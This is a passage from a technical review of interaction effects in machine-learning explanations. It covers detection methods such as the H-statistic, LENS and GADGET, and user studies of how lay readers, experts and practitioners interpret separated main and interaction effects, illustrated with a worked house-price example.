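Oh acknowledges that his method is slightly less accurate than k-SII at finding interacting pairs. The H-statistic found every pair in the random forests but failed badly on the neural networks. When Oh averaged the three other methods' values over predictions, each method ranked all the true pairs first wherever it applied, so the networks had learned the right interactions.

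Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, found the same weakness in an independent test on twelve functions. With XGBoost, the squared H-statistic ranked 48 percent of the true pairs in its top 15. Without its denominator, the statistic ranked 88 percent of them in the top 15, about the same as SHAP interaction values at 87 percent. Most of the false pairs in the squared H-statistic's top 15 consisted of two irrelevant features.

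A more accurate model may not solve this problem. Gao and Sun show that a spurious interaction between features that have no main effects, like the one between house number and door colour, can keep a score of 1 no matter how weak it becomes.

### In the model or in the data

Researchers can count correct pairs in these tests because they wrote the functions themselves. They cannot do this with real data. According to Gao and Sun, a fitted model also fits noise, so it has some interaction for nearly every pair of features, even when the data have none.

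The LENS method trains two models of the same kind on separate parts of the data and checks whether the second reproduces the interactions of the first. In one split of 678,013 French motor insurance policies, the strongest interaction was between a vehicle's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78 percent of the pattern. Much of that pattern came from new cars of one brand, which had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of that brand. The interaction between a vehicle's age and its region ranked fifth of 36, but the second model reproduced only 3 percent of it. Each model had learned its own regional corrections for new cars, often from few policies, and the two sets of corrections did not match. An analyst who kept the five highest-scoring pairs would have reported this interaction as a finding.

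Two models can also make the same error. Gao and Sun trained pairs of neural networks on an additive function of 50 features, which has no interactions. The two networks in each pair learned such similar faint interactions that a test without a minimum strength kept 403 of the 1,225 feature pairs on average. LENS therefore also requires the strength of a reproduced interaction to be at least 2 percent of the spread of the predictions.

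Results are harder to interpret when features are correlated. Gao and Sun built an interaction between two features into simulated data and added a noisy copy of each. In 19 of 20 runs with XGBoost, LENS reported the true pair and two pairs that included copies, because both models had learned those interactions too. In 56 of 60 runs with neural networks, it reported only the true pair. Correlation also affects Oh's labels. When one feature was a near-copy of another, XGBoost relied mainly on one of the two, and the copy got the label "inactive" in 72 percent of cases. That label is correct for the model, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the copy contains no information about the outcome.

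## How people read separated main and interaction effects

An explanation can separate main effects from interactions correctly and still mislead people who do not know how to read it. The evidence suggests that most people cannot read such a split without help, but much of it is indirect. The most direct study recruited machine-learning experts and explained the display to them first, so it did not test unaided reading. Other studies tested related skills, such as reading a plot of two features or guessing a model's output from a list of numbers.

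The readers also differ, so a result for one group is weak evidence about another. Lay users have no training in machine learning, domain experts know the subject but not necessarily the model, and machine-learning practitioners know how models work.

### Machine-learning experts and the dotted line

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) is a tool that explains a prediction by drawing a curve and redrawing it as features are added one at a time. In the paper's main example, a model predicts hourly bike rentals. The first curve shows the average prediction for each hour of the day over all the data. To explain the prediction for a winter weekend, FINCH redraws the curve using only weekend rows, then only winter weekend rows. The weekend curve has a single afternoon peak instead of the two rush-hour peaks. Exact matches are rare for continuous features, so FINCH uses the 50 or more rows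 most similar to the case.

An optional view splits the effect of the newest feature in two. Let y be the feature on the horizontal axis, c the mean prediction, and f_X(y) the influence of the features already included. When the user adds a feature Z, the new curve is

c + f_X(y) + a_Z + g(y)

where a_Z is the main effect of Z and g(y) is its interaction with all the features included before it. FINCH computes a_Z from the average prediction for the rows that match the case on Z alone. It is a single number, so adding it moves the previous curve up or down without changing its shape. FINCH draws the shifted curve as a blue dotted line and the actual new curve as a solid purple one. The gap between them is the interaction. In the bike example, winter lowers the whole curve. The gap shows that winter mornings have even fewer rentals than this shift implies, and winter evenings slightly more.

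The house table gives a small version of the same plot. Put size on the horizontal axis, add a good location, and let the four kinds of house be equally common:

| | Small | Big |
|---|---|---|
| Previous curve (size only) | 175 | 325 |
| Dotted line (previous curve plus 50 for a good location) | 225 | 375 |
| Actual curve (houses in good locations) | 200 | 400 |
| Gap (interaction) | −25 | +25 |

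These are the values from the functional ANOVA. To find them in the plot, a reader has to look only at the distance between the actual curve and the dotted line, and ignore the distance between the actual curve and the previous one, which is the total effect of location.

Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five people, all of them professors, researchers or students in machine learning or people with considerable experience from an earlier job. All five knew SHAP, four knew partial dependence plots, and one had helped define the tool's requirements. The participants first completed guided tasks on the bike data that introduced FINCH's features, then worked independently on a model of diabetes risk.

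All five participants quickly understood how a curve in FINCH changes when it covers only part of the data, and with some help they all understood what happens when more features are added. They all struggled with the separated view, the hardest part of the tool, though three eventually felt they understood it. FINCH still scored 82 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, which Kleinau and colleagues describe as excellent. That score is for the whole tool, so it can be high even if one optional view is hard to use.

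The participants were experts who had a guided introduction. Lay users without one would probably struggle more, but this study did not test them. Based on the sessions, Kleinau and colleagues suggest that the view may need significant reworking or a more extensive tutorial, but they tried neither. The three participants' sense that they understood the view is also self-reported rather than tested.

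Even someone who reads the gap correctly can draw the wrong conclusion about the model. FINCH averages only over rows that exist, which avoids impossible cases such as July in winter but is a form of conditional replacement, so correlation between features affects the gap. In the town where most big houses are in good locations, the gap for a big house in a good location would be −65, even though the model adds more for size in a good location than in a bad one.

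### Additive curves, trees and rules

Tan and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation in a larger study of 50 people, who were either doctoral students in science and engineering or college-educated people who had taken a machine-learning course. Each participant saw one explanation of a neural network that predicts bike rentals: a set of additive curves with one plot per feature, a decision tree, a linear equation or a list of five rules.

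| Task | Curves, 5 features | Tree, 5 features | Curves, 2 features | Tree, 2 features | Linear, 2 features | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Described the morning and afternoon peaks | 75% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Calculated how a change in temperature alters the prediction | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
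| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |

Judging by the percentages, the groups were small, with about twelve people in each of the first two columns, seven in each of the next two and six in each of the last two, so 14 percent in the middle columns is one person. Still, the best format depended fairly clearly on the task. Additive curves worked best for ranking features and finding the data error, and they made the daily pattern easy to see. The small tree and the linear equation worked best for calculating a change.

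Tan and colleagues conclude that practitioners made better use of additive explanations than of non-additive ones. However, the non-additive explanations in the study were trees and rules, which do not separate main effects from interactions. Participants never saw additive curves with separate plots for pairs of features, so the study does not show whether people can read such plots.

The researchers had built an explanation with pairwise interaction terms and measured how well it predicted the real outcomes. On the bike data, the additive curves alone had an error of 0.98. Adding pairwise terms reduced it to 0.60, compared with 0.38 for the neural network. On a dataset of loans, the pairwise terms reduced the error from 2.35 to 2.13, and the network's error was 1.91. They made almost no difference on the other three datasets. The user study used the bike data, where leaving out interactions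 increased the error most, but showed participants only the additive curves.

Three quarters of the people who saw five additive curves described the morning and afternoon peaks in rentals, and Tan and colleagues reasonably treat this as a success. But the curve averages over working days and weekends, and the FINCH example, which also uses bike-sharing data, shows that the rush-hour peaks disappear at weekends. A participant could read the plot correctly and still be wrong about how the time of day affects rentals on a Sunday.

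The calculation task also shows that people can struggle to read an explanation even when no interaction is involved. Participants had to work out how predicted demand changes at 11 o'clock when the temperature rises from 15 to 20. In an additive explanation the hour makes no difference, so the answer is the difference between two heights on the temperature curve. Only a third of the people with five curves got this right, and only one in seven of those with two curves. Reading the gap in FINCH also requires comparing heights on a plot, so some of the difficulty there may come from reading the plot rather than from understanding interactions.

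### Lay users and a heatmap

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 adults aged 19 to 73 in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of machine learning, data science or AI. The participants imagined using AI to price a house, check their risk of diabetes, decide whether to buy a self-driving car or prepare for an exam on birds. A researcher walked them through cards, which showed different forms of explanation, and answered their questions. They then chose, ranked and combined the cards they found most useful for a particular purpose, such as deciding whether to trust a prediction.

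All participants understood explanations that give each feature its own importance, like a bar chart. The card for interactions was a heatmap with one feature on each axis and colour showing the prediction, such as diabetes risk by age and body weight. Only a few participants could interpret it correctly, even though a researcher was there to explain it.

This is the most relevant result on lay users, but it has two limits. The cards were mock-ups for a design exercise, and the interviews covered what people found useful, without scoring how well they read the cards. The heatmap also shows the joint effect of two features, which combines the main effects and the interaction. For the house table, it would have four coloured cells for 150, 200, 250 and 400. To see the interaction, a reader has to compare the colour change between small and big in one location with the change in the other. The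 result shows that lay users have trouble with an ordinary two-feature plot. A separated display might be easier because the subtraction is already done, or harder because the separated effects are more abstract.

The interviews also show how loosely people use the idea of features acting together. One participant objected to a line plot of house size against price because a small new house can cost more than a large old one. A purely additive model, with one amount for size and another for age, can produce the same prices, though Jin and colleagues present the objection as a complaint that the plot ignores interactions. Another participant wanted to select two features and see whether there was "some correlation between them", which is different from an interaction. A third noticed that blood sugar contributed more to the predicted risk than calorie intake did and decided to focus on blood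 sugar alone, which Jin and colleagues point out ignores how the two are related.

People in all these examples understood that several features matter. That is easier than understanding that one feature's effect depends on another, so a test that does not distinguish between the two could overstate how well lay users read interactions.

### Crowd workers who guessed a model's predictions

Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022) report a more encouraging result in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*. They developed SPAM, a kind of model that adds up scores for single features and for combinations of features. To test whether the pairwise scores help people, they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These workers are closer to lay users than to practitioners.

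The models classified photographs of birds using attributes such as wing colour. Each explanation listed the seven most important terms with their weights. Participants first studied eight photographs with explanations, four that the model had assigned to species A and four to species B. They then saw five new explanations without the photographs and guessed which species the model had predicted. Each experiment had 150 participants. Dubey and colleagues excluded everyone who got the first guess wrong, to remove people who were not performing well, and scored the rest on the other four guesses.

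Participants guessed correctly 71 percent of the time with explanations that included pairs, 67 percent with a linear model, and 65 percent with a neural network explained by LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. Random guessing would give 50 percent. The advantage over LIME was statistically clear (p = 0.0002), but the advantage over the linear model was much less certain (p = 0.038, one-sided test).

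One objection is that a pair names two features, so the explanations with pairs contained more information. On average, 3.1 of the seven terms were pairs, so the list named about ten features, counting repeats, instead of seven. Dubey and colleagues anticipated this and varied the number of terms. For both SPAM and LIME, accuracy was highest with seven terms and fell when they added more. The extra features in a longer LIME explanation did not help, which weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because they counted terms rather than features and did not vary the length for the linear model, which was the closer competitor. The three groups also saw explanations of different models, and some models' predictions may be easier to guess.

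Participants could succeed at the task without understanding an interaction, either by noticing that a certain pair of attributes often appeared with species B or by adding up the weights. The pairwise terms were also products that are zero when either attribute is absent, like the interaction of 100 in the house table when the small house in a bad location is the reference. They were not pure effects measured from an average bird. The study is fair evidence that lay readers can use a few pairwise entries in a short list without being overwhelmed, but not that they can say what a pairwise entry means.

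### Confidence before and after a test

People tend to overestimate how well they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the "illusion of explanatory depth." In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people who read Shapley values. They ran supervised sessions with 40 people and an online study with 107 crowd workers. Most participants in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

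Participants saw a table of 16 loan applications, each with a default risk predicted by a random forest. Cells were red if the feature value raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger Shapley values. Participants could sort the table, load other applications and enter hypothetical ones. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 7 meant understanding the effects of individual feature values and possible interactions between them. They then wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw their results, rating their understanding again after each step.

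| | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before any explanation | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Share whose rating fell after the exploration | 63% | 72% |
| Correct answers out of eight | 2.85 | 2.66 |

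Random guessing would give 1.86 correct answers, so the participants had learned something, but much less than their ratings suggested. Writing an explanation was enough to lower the supervised group's ratings. The online group stayed confident while answering the questions, which is worrying because they got most of them wrong. They lowered their ratings only after seeing their scores.

Chromik and colleagues suggest that Shapley values encourage this overconfidence because they hide complex behaviour, including interactions, behind simple numbers. This is plausible because interactions can give the same feature value different Shapley values for different applicants, so a reader who learns one rule from a few rows may apply it wrongly to others. But no participant saw interaction values, so the study cannot show that hidden interactions caused the errors, or that separating them would have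 helped. It does give a reason to be careful with self-ratings in other studies, such as the usability score for FINCH.

### Domain experts and the missing "why"

There is less evidence on domain experts. Kleinau and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which experts preferred to see interactions, such as the one between systolic and diastolic blood pressure. This preference does not show that the experts read interactions correctly.

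In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) tested a visual tool on a specialised problem in meteorology. A random forest classified events by whether a weather model, observations or both indicated ice in the clouds. The tool has one row for each feature, with the feature's values divided into ranges. Colours show the average attribution in each range according to three methods, and squares show how many of the forest's decision rules use that range.

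Three experts tried it after a walkthrough. Two specialised in visualisation, and only the third, who specialised in meteorological data, was a domain expert. All three agreed that they could identify the features driving a prediction, but when they rated "I understand why the model made this prediction", one agreed and two were unsure. All three found it harder to see why the model made a prediction than which features were important, which Kathirgamanathan and colleagues link to interactions between features. The meteorologist had more trouble than the others relating the rules to the attributions.

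This result is more about missing information than misreading, because XALIGN does not display separate main and interaction effects. Its rules may combine several conditions, but the squares count conditions separately for each feature, so a user cannot see which ones occur together. The study shows that experts can notice that something is missing when a display shows only the importance of single features, but three people are too few to compare domain experts with visualisation specialists.

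### Psychologists reading their own results

In *Definition and Interpretation of Interaction Effects* (1989), Ralph Rosnow and Robert Rosenthal surveyed published psychology articles and concluded that psychologists rarely interpreted interactions correctly, despite being domain experts with statistical training and plenty of time to interpret their own data. They thought the usual mistake was to treat the pattern of average results across experimental conditions as the interaction. Those averages also contain the main effects, and Rosnow and Rosenthal argued that the interaction is only what remains after subtracting them.

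In the house table, the psychologists would look at the prices of 150, 250, 200 and 400, while Rosnow and Rosenthal would look at the remainders of +25, −25, −25 and +25. A researcher looking at the prices might cite the high price of the big house in a good location as proof of an interaction, but that house would still be the most expensive if the model were additive and it cost 300.

Donald Meyer objected to their conclusion in a 1991 reply, defending the use of condition averages. Rosnow and Rosenthal answered that these averages combine the interaction with the main effects, unless all the main effects are zero. Richard Petty and colleagues returned to the dispute in 1996, arguing that psychological hypotheses are often about the averages.

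The house table supports part of each position. The prices and the remainders give the same second difference, since 400 − 200 − 250 + 150 and 25 + 25 + 25 + 25 are both 100. A researcher can therefore learn about the interaction by comparing the gains from size in the two locations, without calculating any remainders. Remainders can also be misread. In a bad location they fall from +25 for a small house to −25 for a big one, so a careless reader could conclude that a bigger house is worth less there, when its price is 100 higher.

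How many psychologists made a mistake therefore depends partly on what counts as a correct interpretation. The survey is good evidence that trained researchers do not usually separate interactions from main effects in the way Rosnow and Rosenthal recommend, but weaker evidence that they misunderstood their experiments. Economists made a clearer error when they misread product terms, as Ai and Norton documented, because the coefficient can have the opposite sign to the effect they described.

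### Concept, display or number of items

Readers could have trouble because the concept is difficult, the display is poor, or there is too much to look at. The studies were not designed to separate these causes, but some comparisons within them help to do so.

The number of items matters for some tasks. In the study by Tan and colleagues, everyone with a two-feature tree calculated the change in the prediction correctly, compared with a quarter of those with a five-feature tree. Crowd workers in the SPAM study became less accurate when the list had more than seven terms. But list length cannot explain what happened with FINCH, because its separated view adds only one dotted line. The plot also had up to three other curves, shading and two vertical axes, so clutter may have contributed.

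The display format also affects how well people read an explanation. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the two-feature curves and the linear equation were both additive, so neither contained interactions. Only 14 percent of the people with curves calculated the change correctly, compared with 83 percent of those with the equation. The groups were tiny and the two explanations did not describe identical relationships, but a difference this large suggests that people find it hard to read exact changes from a curve. The contrast between bar charts and heatmaps in the interviews by Jin and colleagues is harder to interpret, because the heatmap both looked different and contained more complicated information.

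The best evidence that the concept itself is hard comes from FINCH. The same five experts, with the same tool and data, could follow how the curve changed when they added a feature, but struggled when the tool divided that change into a main effect and an interaction. In the house table, the first kind of statement is "size adds 100 in a bad location and 200 in a good one", and the second is "the interaction for the big house in a good location is +25". A reader can check the first against the table's four prices. To understand the second, they have to know that the reference is an average house, that both main effects are averages, and that 25 is the part of the price difference the main effects don't account for. The psychologists' habit of looking at condition averages fits this explanation, since those averages are also easier to connect with actual cases.

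The concept is therefore the most likely main reason people struggle with separated effects, although the evidence is far from conclusive. The experts already knew plots that resemble FINCH's ordinary curves, and they saw the separated effects in only one format, so a different drawing of the same split might have worked better. To find out, researchers would have to show comparable groups the same split, with each group seeing it as a plot, a small table or a sentence. They would also have to vary the number of features and score people's answers instead of asking whether they understood. Lay users, domain experts and practitioners would need separate tests, because a format that suits someone who builds models may not suit a homeowner or a doctor.

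## Tutorials, displays and wording meant to help readers

If readers struggle mainly with the concept of an interaction, the obvious remedy is to teach it. The most relevant tests of this remedy come from statistics courses, where students learn to find main effects and interactions in experimental results.

### Lessons on main effects and interactions

Ali and Peebles (2018), in *The effect of graphical format and instruction*, tested 76 psychology students on graphs of three variables, such as a plant's uptake of carbon dioxide by plant type and treatment. The students took a test, heard a 25-minute lecture on reading such graphs, and took a similar test two weeks later. Their scores rose considerably, mostly on questions of medium difficulty, such as comparing averages. The hardest questions, which covered main effects and interactions, were worth only 6 of the 31 points. Improvement on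 those questions was not statistically significant for students with bar graphs (p = 0.022, against a corrected threshold of 0.017) or line graphs (p = 0.134).

All the students heard the lecture, so the study can't separate the lecture's effect from the effect of having taken the test before. The two tests also used different graphs in a fixed order, and the second pair of graphs may have been easier.

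Cross, Imundo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There a Main Effect?*, did have an untrained group. They wrote an online module on main effects and interactions in experiments with two factors of two levels each, the same structure as the house table. The 96 students who completed the first version did no better on related exam questions than a section of the same course without the module. They then added a worked example and more varied exercises, and had students do the whole activity with peers. The next 126 students did better on the exam. This is the best evidence that teaching can help, but the course sections compared may have differed in other ways, and it is unclear which of the three changes mattered.

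A short definition is probably not enough to help readers recognise interactions. Hood, Graber and Brase (2020), in *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types*, showed 128 undergraduates a page that defined "main effect" and "interaction" and worked through two examples. Shorter definitions then stayed on the screen above each of 48 graphs. The students recognised main effects and the absence of any effect fairly well, but struggled with interactions. The researchers had excluded 11 people who scored at or below chance, so the average student may be worse at reading these graphs than the results suggest.

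People can also find a tutorial useful without becoming very good at the task it teaches. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested several tutorials on detecting deception. People who took any of them were more accurate than people without training, but reached only about 60 percent accuracy. The tutorials worked about equally well. Nearly three quarters of 400 participants called their tutorial useful.

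None of these experiments isolates how much a tutorial helps people read the interaction effects of a machine-learning model. The statistics courses taught the concept using experimental results rather than model explanations, and they did not randomly assign students to trained and untrained groups.

### Answering readers' questions

A conversation, unlike a tutorial, can address whatever a particular reader has misunderstood. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested this with 120 people and models that classify images. Participants saw explanations, produced by either LIME or Grad-CAM, that marked the image regions behind each prediction. They had to choose the most accurate of three models. All three gave the same answers for the images shown, so only the explanations could help participants choose. Half of the participants then chatted with a human expert,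 whom they believed to be an automated system. The others spent 15 minutes reading the explanation by themselves. Everyone then repeated the task.

| Correct choices | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% |

Guessing would give 33 percent, so people with LIME explanations started close to chance. More time alone with an explanation hardly helped, but talking to an expert did. Many of the participants' questions were about basic machine learning ideas and how the explanation method works, which a designer could explain in advance. But the explanations did not separate main effects from interactions, so the study provides only indirect evidence about these effects.

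Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) used a chatbot and a model of credit decisions in *Explanation Navigator*. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning. Four of them used the sign and size of a feature's Shapley value to predict what would happen if the feature increased. All nine assumed that a curve showing how one applicant's score changes with a feature also applied to other applicants, which is true only if the feature doesn't interact with others. In the house table, someone who saw that size adds 200 to one house would wrongly expect it to add 200 to every house.

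Showing the interviewees several kinds of explanation side by side did not reliably correct such mistakes. Some took the extra charts as confirmation of what they already believed. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first explains why the current chart cannot answer a question, and then provides one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who had to answer without the chatbot's help after a practice period. The table shows how often they recognised that a chart did not contain the answer to a question:

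| Practice | Shapley values | Curves for one applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and a brief note | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that explains the chart's limits | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also provides another chart | 66% | 61% |

"Cannot tell" was the correct answer to six of the ten questions, but accuracy on the other four also rose, from 68 to 80 percent for people with Shapley values and the full chatbot. This suggests that the chatbot did more than teach people to answer "cannot tell". The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, so extra practice may account for part of the gain. The test came right after the practice, so it does not show how long the improvement lasts.

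### Lines, bars, heatmaps and networks

A better display might help readers who understand the concept but can't find the interaction in the picture. A line chart can show the same four house prices as two lines, one for each location, with size on the horizontal axis. One line rises from 150 to 250 and the other from 200 to 400, so they are not parallel, which shows the interaction. A bar chart can show the same prices as four bars in two pairs.

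Ali and Peebles randomly gave students either line graphs or bar graphs, and the students with bar graphs did better both before and after the lecture. Format accounted for about 17 percent of the variation between students, though one sentence in the paper describes this as a 17 percent higher score, which is a different quantity. Their explanation is that people reading line graphs follow the lines and match the colours to the legend, but have trouble picking out the points that belong to each value on the horizontal axis. In a bar graph, each bar stands for one combination. In an earlier experiment, adding colour cues to the horizontal axis made line graphs as easy to read as bar graphs, which supports this explanation.

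Hood and colleagues compared more elaborate formats for showing three continuous variables: coloured dots, a contour plot similar to a heatmap, and three-dimensional plots that students could or could not rotate. Main effects were harder to see in the fixed three-dimensional plot, but not in the one students could rotate. No format made interactions easy to see. Lay users interviewed by Jin and colleagues also had trouble with the heatmap, and these results suggest that the format was not the only reason.

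In software for Shapley values, each bar in a bar chart shows a feature's contribution instead of a prediction. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared these bar charts with waterfall plots and force plots, using predicted house prices in Boston. A waterfall plot lines up the contributions end to end, from the average prediction to the final one. A force plot puts them in a single strip, with positive contributions on one side and negative ones on the other. The 546 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered questions about which features mattered, whether they raised or lowered the predicted price, and what several features contributed together.

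Overall, people did about as well with bar charts as with waterfall plots, even on the questions about combined contributions, which waterfall plots should make easier. Force plots did worse in the first experiment, mainly when they were the first chart a person saw. In a second experiment with redesigned charts, the evidence for this was weaker. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler and no less effective.

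None of the charts prevented a serious mistake. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91 percent of participants said the price would rise or fall. Shapley values alone cannot answer this question, partly because of interactions.

The study did not include interaction values. Adding a bar for the pair would give the big house in a good location bars of +50, +75 and +25. Crowd workers in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues were able to use pairs in a short list, which is mildly encouraging. But a longer bar for a pair would not show how the two features interact.

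| Display | House example | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Four cells coloured for 150, 200, 250 and 400 | Compare two differences in colour |
| Pair of lines | 150 to 250, and 200 to 400 | Compare two slopes |
| Paired bars | Four bars for the same prices | Compare two differences in height |
| Network | Two dots joined by a line whose thickness represents 25 | Find out elsewhere how the features interact |
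| SHAP matrix | 50 and 75 on the diagonal, 12.5 in the other two cells | Add two cells to get the interaction |
| Bars for feature groups | +50, +75 and +25 | Know what the numbers are relative to |

When a model has many features, networks and matrices help readers find pairs worth examining. Heiß and colleagues point out that a network shows which features interact and how strongly, but not the form of the interaction. The experiments on lines, bars and three-dimensional plots didn't include networks or matrices, so we have little reason to assume that people read them correctly. For a single pair of features with few values, the evidence is strongest for paired bars.

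### Showing fewer effects

An explanation can also contain more than a person can keep in mind, and leaving parts out addresses this problem. Hood and colleagues cite a design principle that a graph should not require readers to keep track of more than about four pieces of information at once. The split of one house price into an average, two main effects and an interaction just meets this limit, but a full split for three features has eight parts.

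*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which 100 people responded more slowly and were less satisfied when explanations were larger. COGAM, a method from 2020, limits the mental effort of reading an additive model by replacing some of its curves with straight lines. This simplifies the display but does not help readers understand interactions, because the model is additive.

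A designer can let readers choose which pair of features to check for an interaction, or can rank the pairs and choose for them. Letting readers choose suits those with a specific question, such as the participant interviewed by Jin and colleagues who wanted to select two features. However, readers who pick by intuition may never open the pair that matters. Ranking avoids this problem, but its usefulness depends on the measure used. Friedman's H-statistic could put a trivial interaction between house number and door colour at the top of the list. Ranking interactions by their effect on the prediction is safer, and readers could then add other pairs themselves.

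Without the interactions, the remaining terms also no longer add up to the prediction. For the big house in a good location, the average plus the main effects is 25 too low. A single entry for "all other combinations" would cover that difference without listing every pair.

### Dividing the data into regions

Another approach avoids interaction numbers altogether. If size adds 100 in bad locations and 200 in good ones, we can describe the two kinds of location separately. Within each, size has one effect and no interaction is left to explain. GADGET, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, searches for such regions automatically. For the effect of size in the house table, it works as follows:

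1. For every house, vary the size, keep everything else the same, and record the predictions. Houses in bad locations go from 150 to 250, and houses in good locations from 200 to 400.
2. Shift each of these curves so that its average is zero. They become −50 to +50 and −100 to +100. This removes differences in price level, so the curves now differ only in shape.
3. Measure how far the curves are from their average, which goes from −75 to +75. Each point is off by 25. For four houses with two points each, the squared distances sum to 8 × 625 = 5,000.
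4. Try dividing the data by the values of the other features, and keep the division that reduces this sum the most. Dividing by location reduces it to zero.
5. Repeat within each region until further divisions bring little improvement, then draw the average curve for each region.

If the big house in a good location cost 300, all the shifted curves would be identical and there would be no reason to divide the data. The spread measures only interactions, because a feature's main effect has the same shape in every curve.

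An earlier method, REPID, finds regions for one feature at a time, so a reader interested in several features may have to remember several sets of regions. GADGET can add up the spread for a group of features and find one set of regions for all of them. In the house table, it could divide equally well by location or by size. The split by location suits an owner planning an extension, while a buyer who has decided on a big house and is comparing streets is better served by the split by size.

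GADGET also works with Shapley values and with accumulated local effects, which add up small changes in the prediction among cases with similar values of the feature. Using accumulated local effects makes GADGET less dependent on unrealistic combinations of feature values when features are correlated.

Regions suit bike rentals, where the hour of the day has one effect on working days and another on other days. They work less well when an effect changes gradually. Suppose the gain from size rises steadily from 100 at the edge of town to 200 in the centre, with houses spread evenly in between. Two regions of equal width would have average gains of 125 and 175. Neighbouring houses on either side of the boundary would get these different figures, although the model adds about 150 for both. More regions would make the steps smaller but give people more to read.

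SAILS, the method of Heiß and colleagues, is meant for gradual changes like this one. It divides the range of the chosen feature, here size, into intervals. In each interval it computes how fast every house's prediction changes with size, then fits an additive model that predicts this rate from the other features. At a given size, the rate differs between houses only because of interactions. For example, x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂ changes with x₁ at the rate 3x₁² + 0.5x₂, so once x₁ is fixed, only the interaction term makes the rate vary.

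The plot SAILS draws depends on the fitted curves. If the curve for distance to the centre is the same at every size, SAILS can show the whole interaction as one curve. If the curves have the same shape but different heights, it can show their common shape. Otherwise it draws a separate curve for each interval. In the example, a reader would see one smooth line instead of two steps. But SAILS centres its curves, so the line would run from −50 to +50 around the average gain of 150. The reader would again have to know what the numbers are relative to, which isn't necessary with GADGET's regions.

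Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET, and Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS, both in simulations and on real datasets. These tests show whether the methods describe a model correctly, but not whether people understand the descriptions.

### The same house in words

For a model with few features, a sentence can do the same job as a division into regions. Here are two explanations of the predicted price of the big house in a good location:

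- **As a list:** average house 250, good location +50, big size +75, location and size together +25, prediction 400.
- **As a sentence:** "Size adds 200 here, but only 100 in a bad location."

The sentence comes directly from the model. Tsang and colleagues describe a way of rearranging a formula with a product term so that one feature's slope depends on the other. For the house table, this gives

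150 + 50G + (100 + 100G)B,

where G is 1 for a good location and B is 1 for a big house. The expression in brackets is the gain from size, which is 100 if G is 0 and 200 if G is 1. A reader can check both figures against the four prices without knowing what an average house costs. The sentence also answers the question that 91 percent of Collaris and colleagues' participants tried to answer from Shapley values.

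But it gives neither the price nor the effect of location, and it does not show that the effect of location also depends on size. A matching sentence about location would be "A good location adds 150 here, but only 50 to a small house". A reader who saw both might add 200 and 150 to the price of 150 for a small house in a bad location, and get 500 instead of 400. Each sentence includes the whole interaction of 100, so the sum counts it twice, while the numbers in the list can be added without double counting.

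The sentence also doesn't show how well the data support it. In the town without big houses in good locations, "Size adds 400 in a good location" would be true of the model, even though its training data included no such houses. A careful version would include this caveat.

With continuous features, the writer also has to choose which values to compare, and one sentence cannot describe a curve that rises and falls. But some complicated interactions are easy to put into words. "A garage matters only if the house is big, in a good location and has a garden" fully describes the garage's effect in the luxury rule, which was very hard to describe with interaction indices.

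The sentence would be safer under the heading "How the effect of size depends on location" than under "Interaction effect". By Rosnow and Rosenthal's (1995) definition, neither the 200 nor the 100 in it is the interaction. To illustrate the mistake they attributed to psychologists, they describe researchers who label a plot of four group averages "interaction effect".

Ali and Peebles' example of a correct reading of an interaction has much the same form as the conditional sentence. It describes how relaxation training affects glucose uptake when a person is fasting and when they are not. The conditional sentence is therefore a sensible choice for lay readers, but Ali and Peebles did not test it as an explanation.

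### Separating the tutorial from the display

An experiment could test these remedies together by randomly assigning people to six groups:

| | Table of effects | Paired bars | Conditional sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial on interactions | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| Unrelated lesson of the same length | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |

The displays would have to contain the same information, or a difference in results between the groups might only show that one group knew more. The table should therefore give the split for all four houses, and the sentences should also include the prices of small houses, so that readers can work out the other two. Everyone in the trained groups should get the same tutorial, based on a plain table of predictions that none of the groups sees later. Otherwise the tutorial would give one display an advantage.

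The test questions need right answers. For the house model, they could include these:

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| How much does the model add if a small house in a good location becomes big? | 200 |
| How much does it add in a bad location? | 100 |
| Does the gain from size depend on location? | Yes |
| Are big houses more common in good locations? | Cannot tell |

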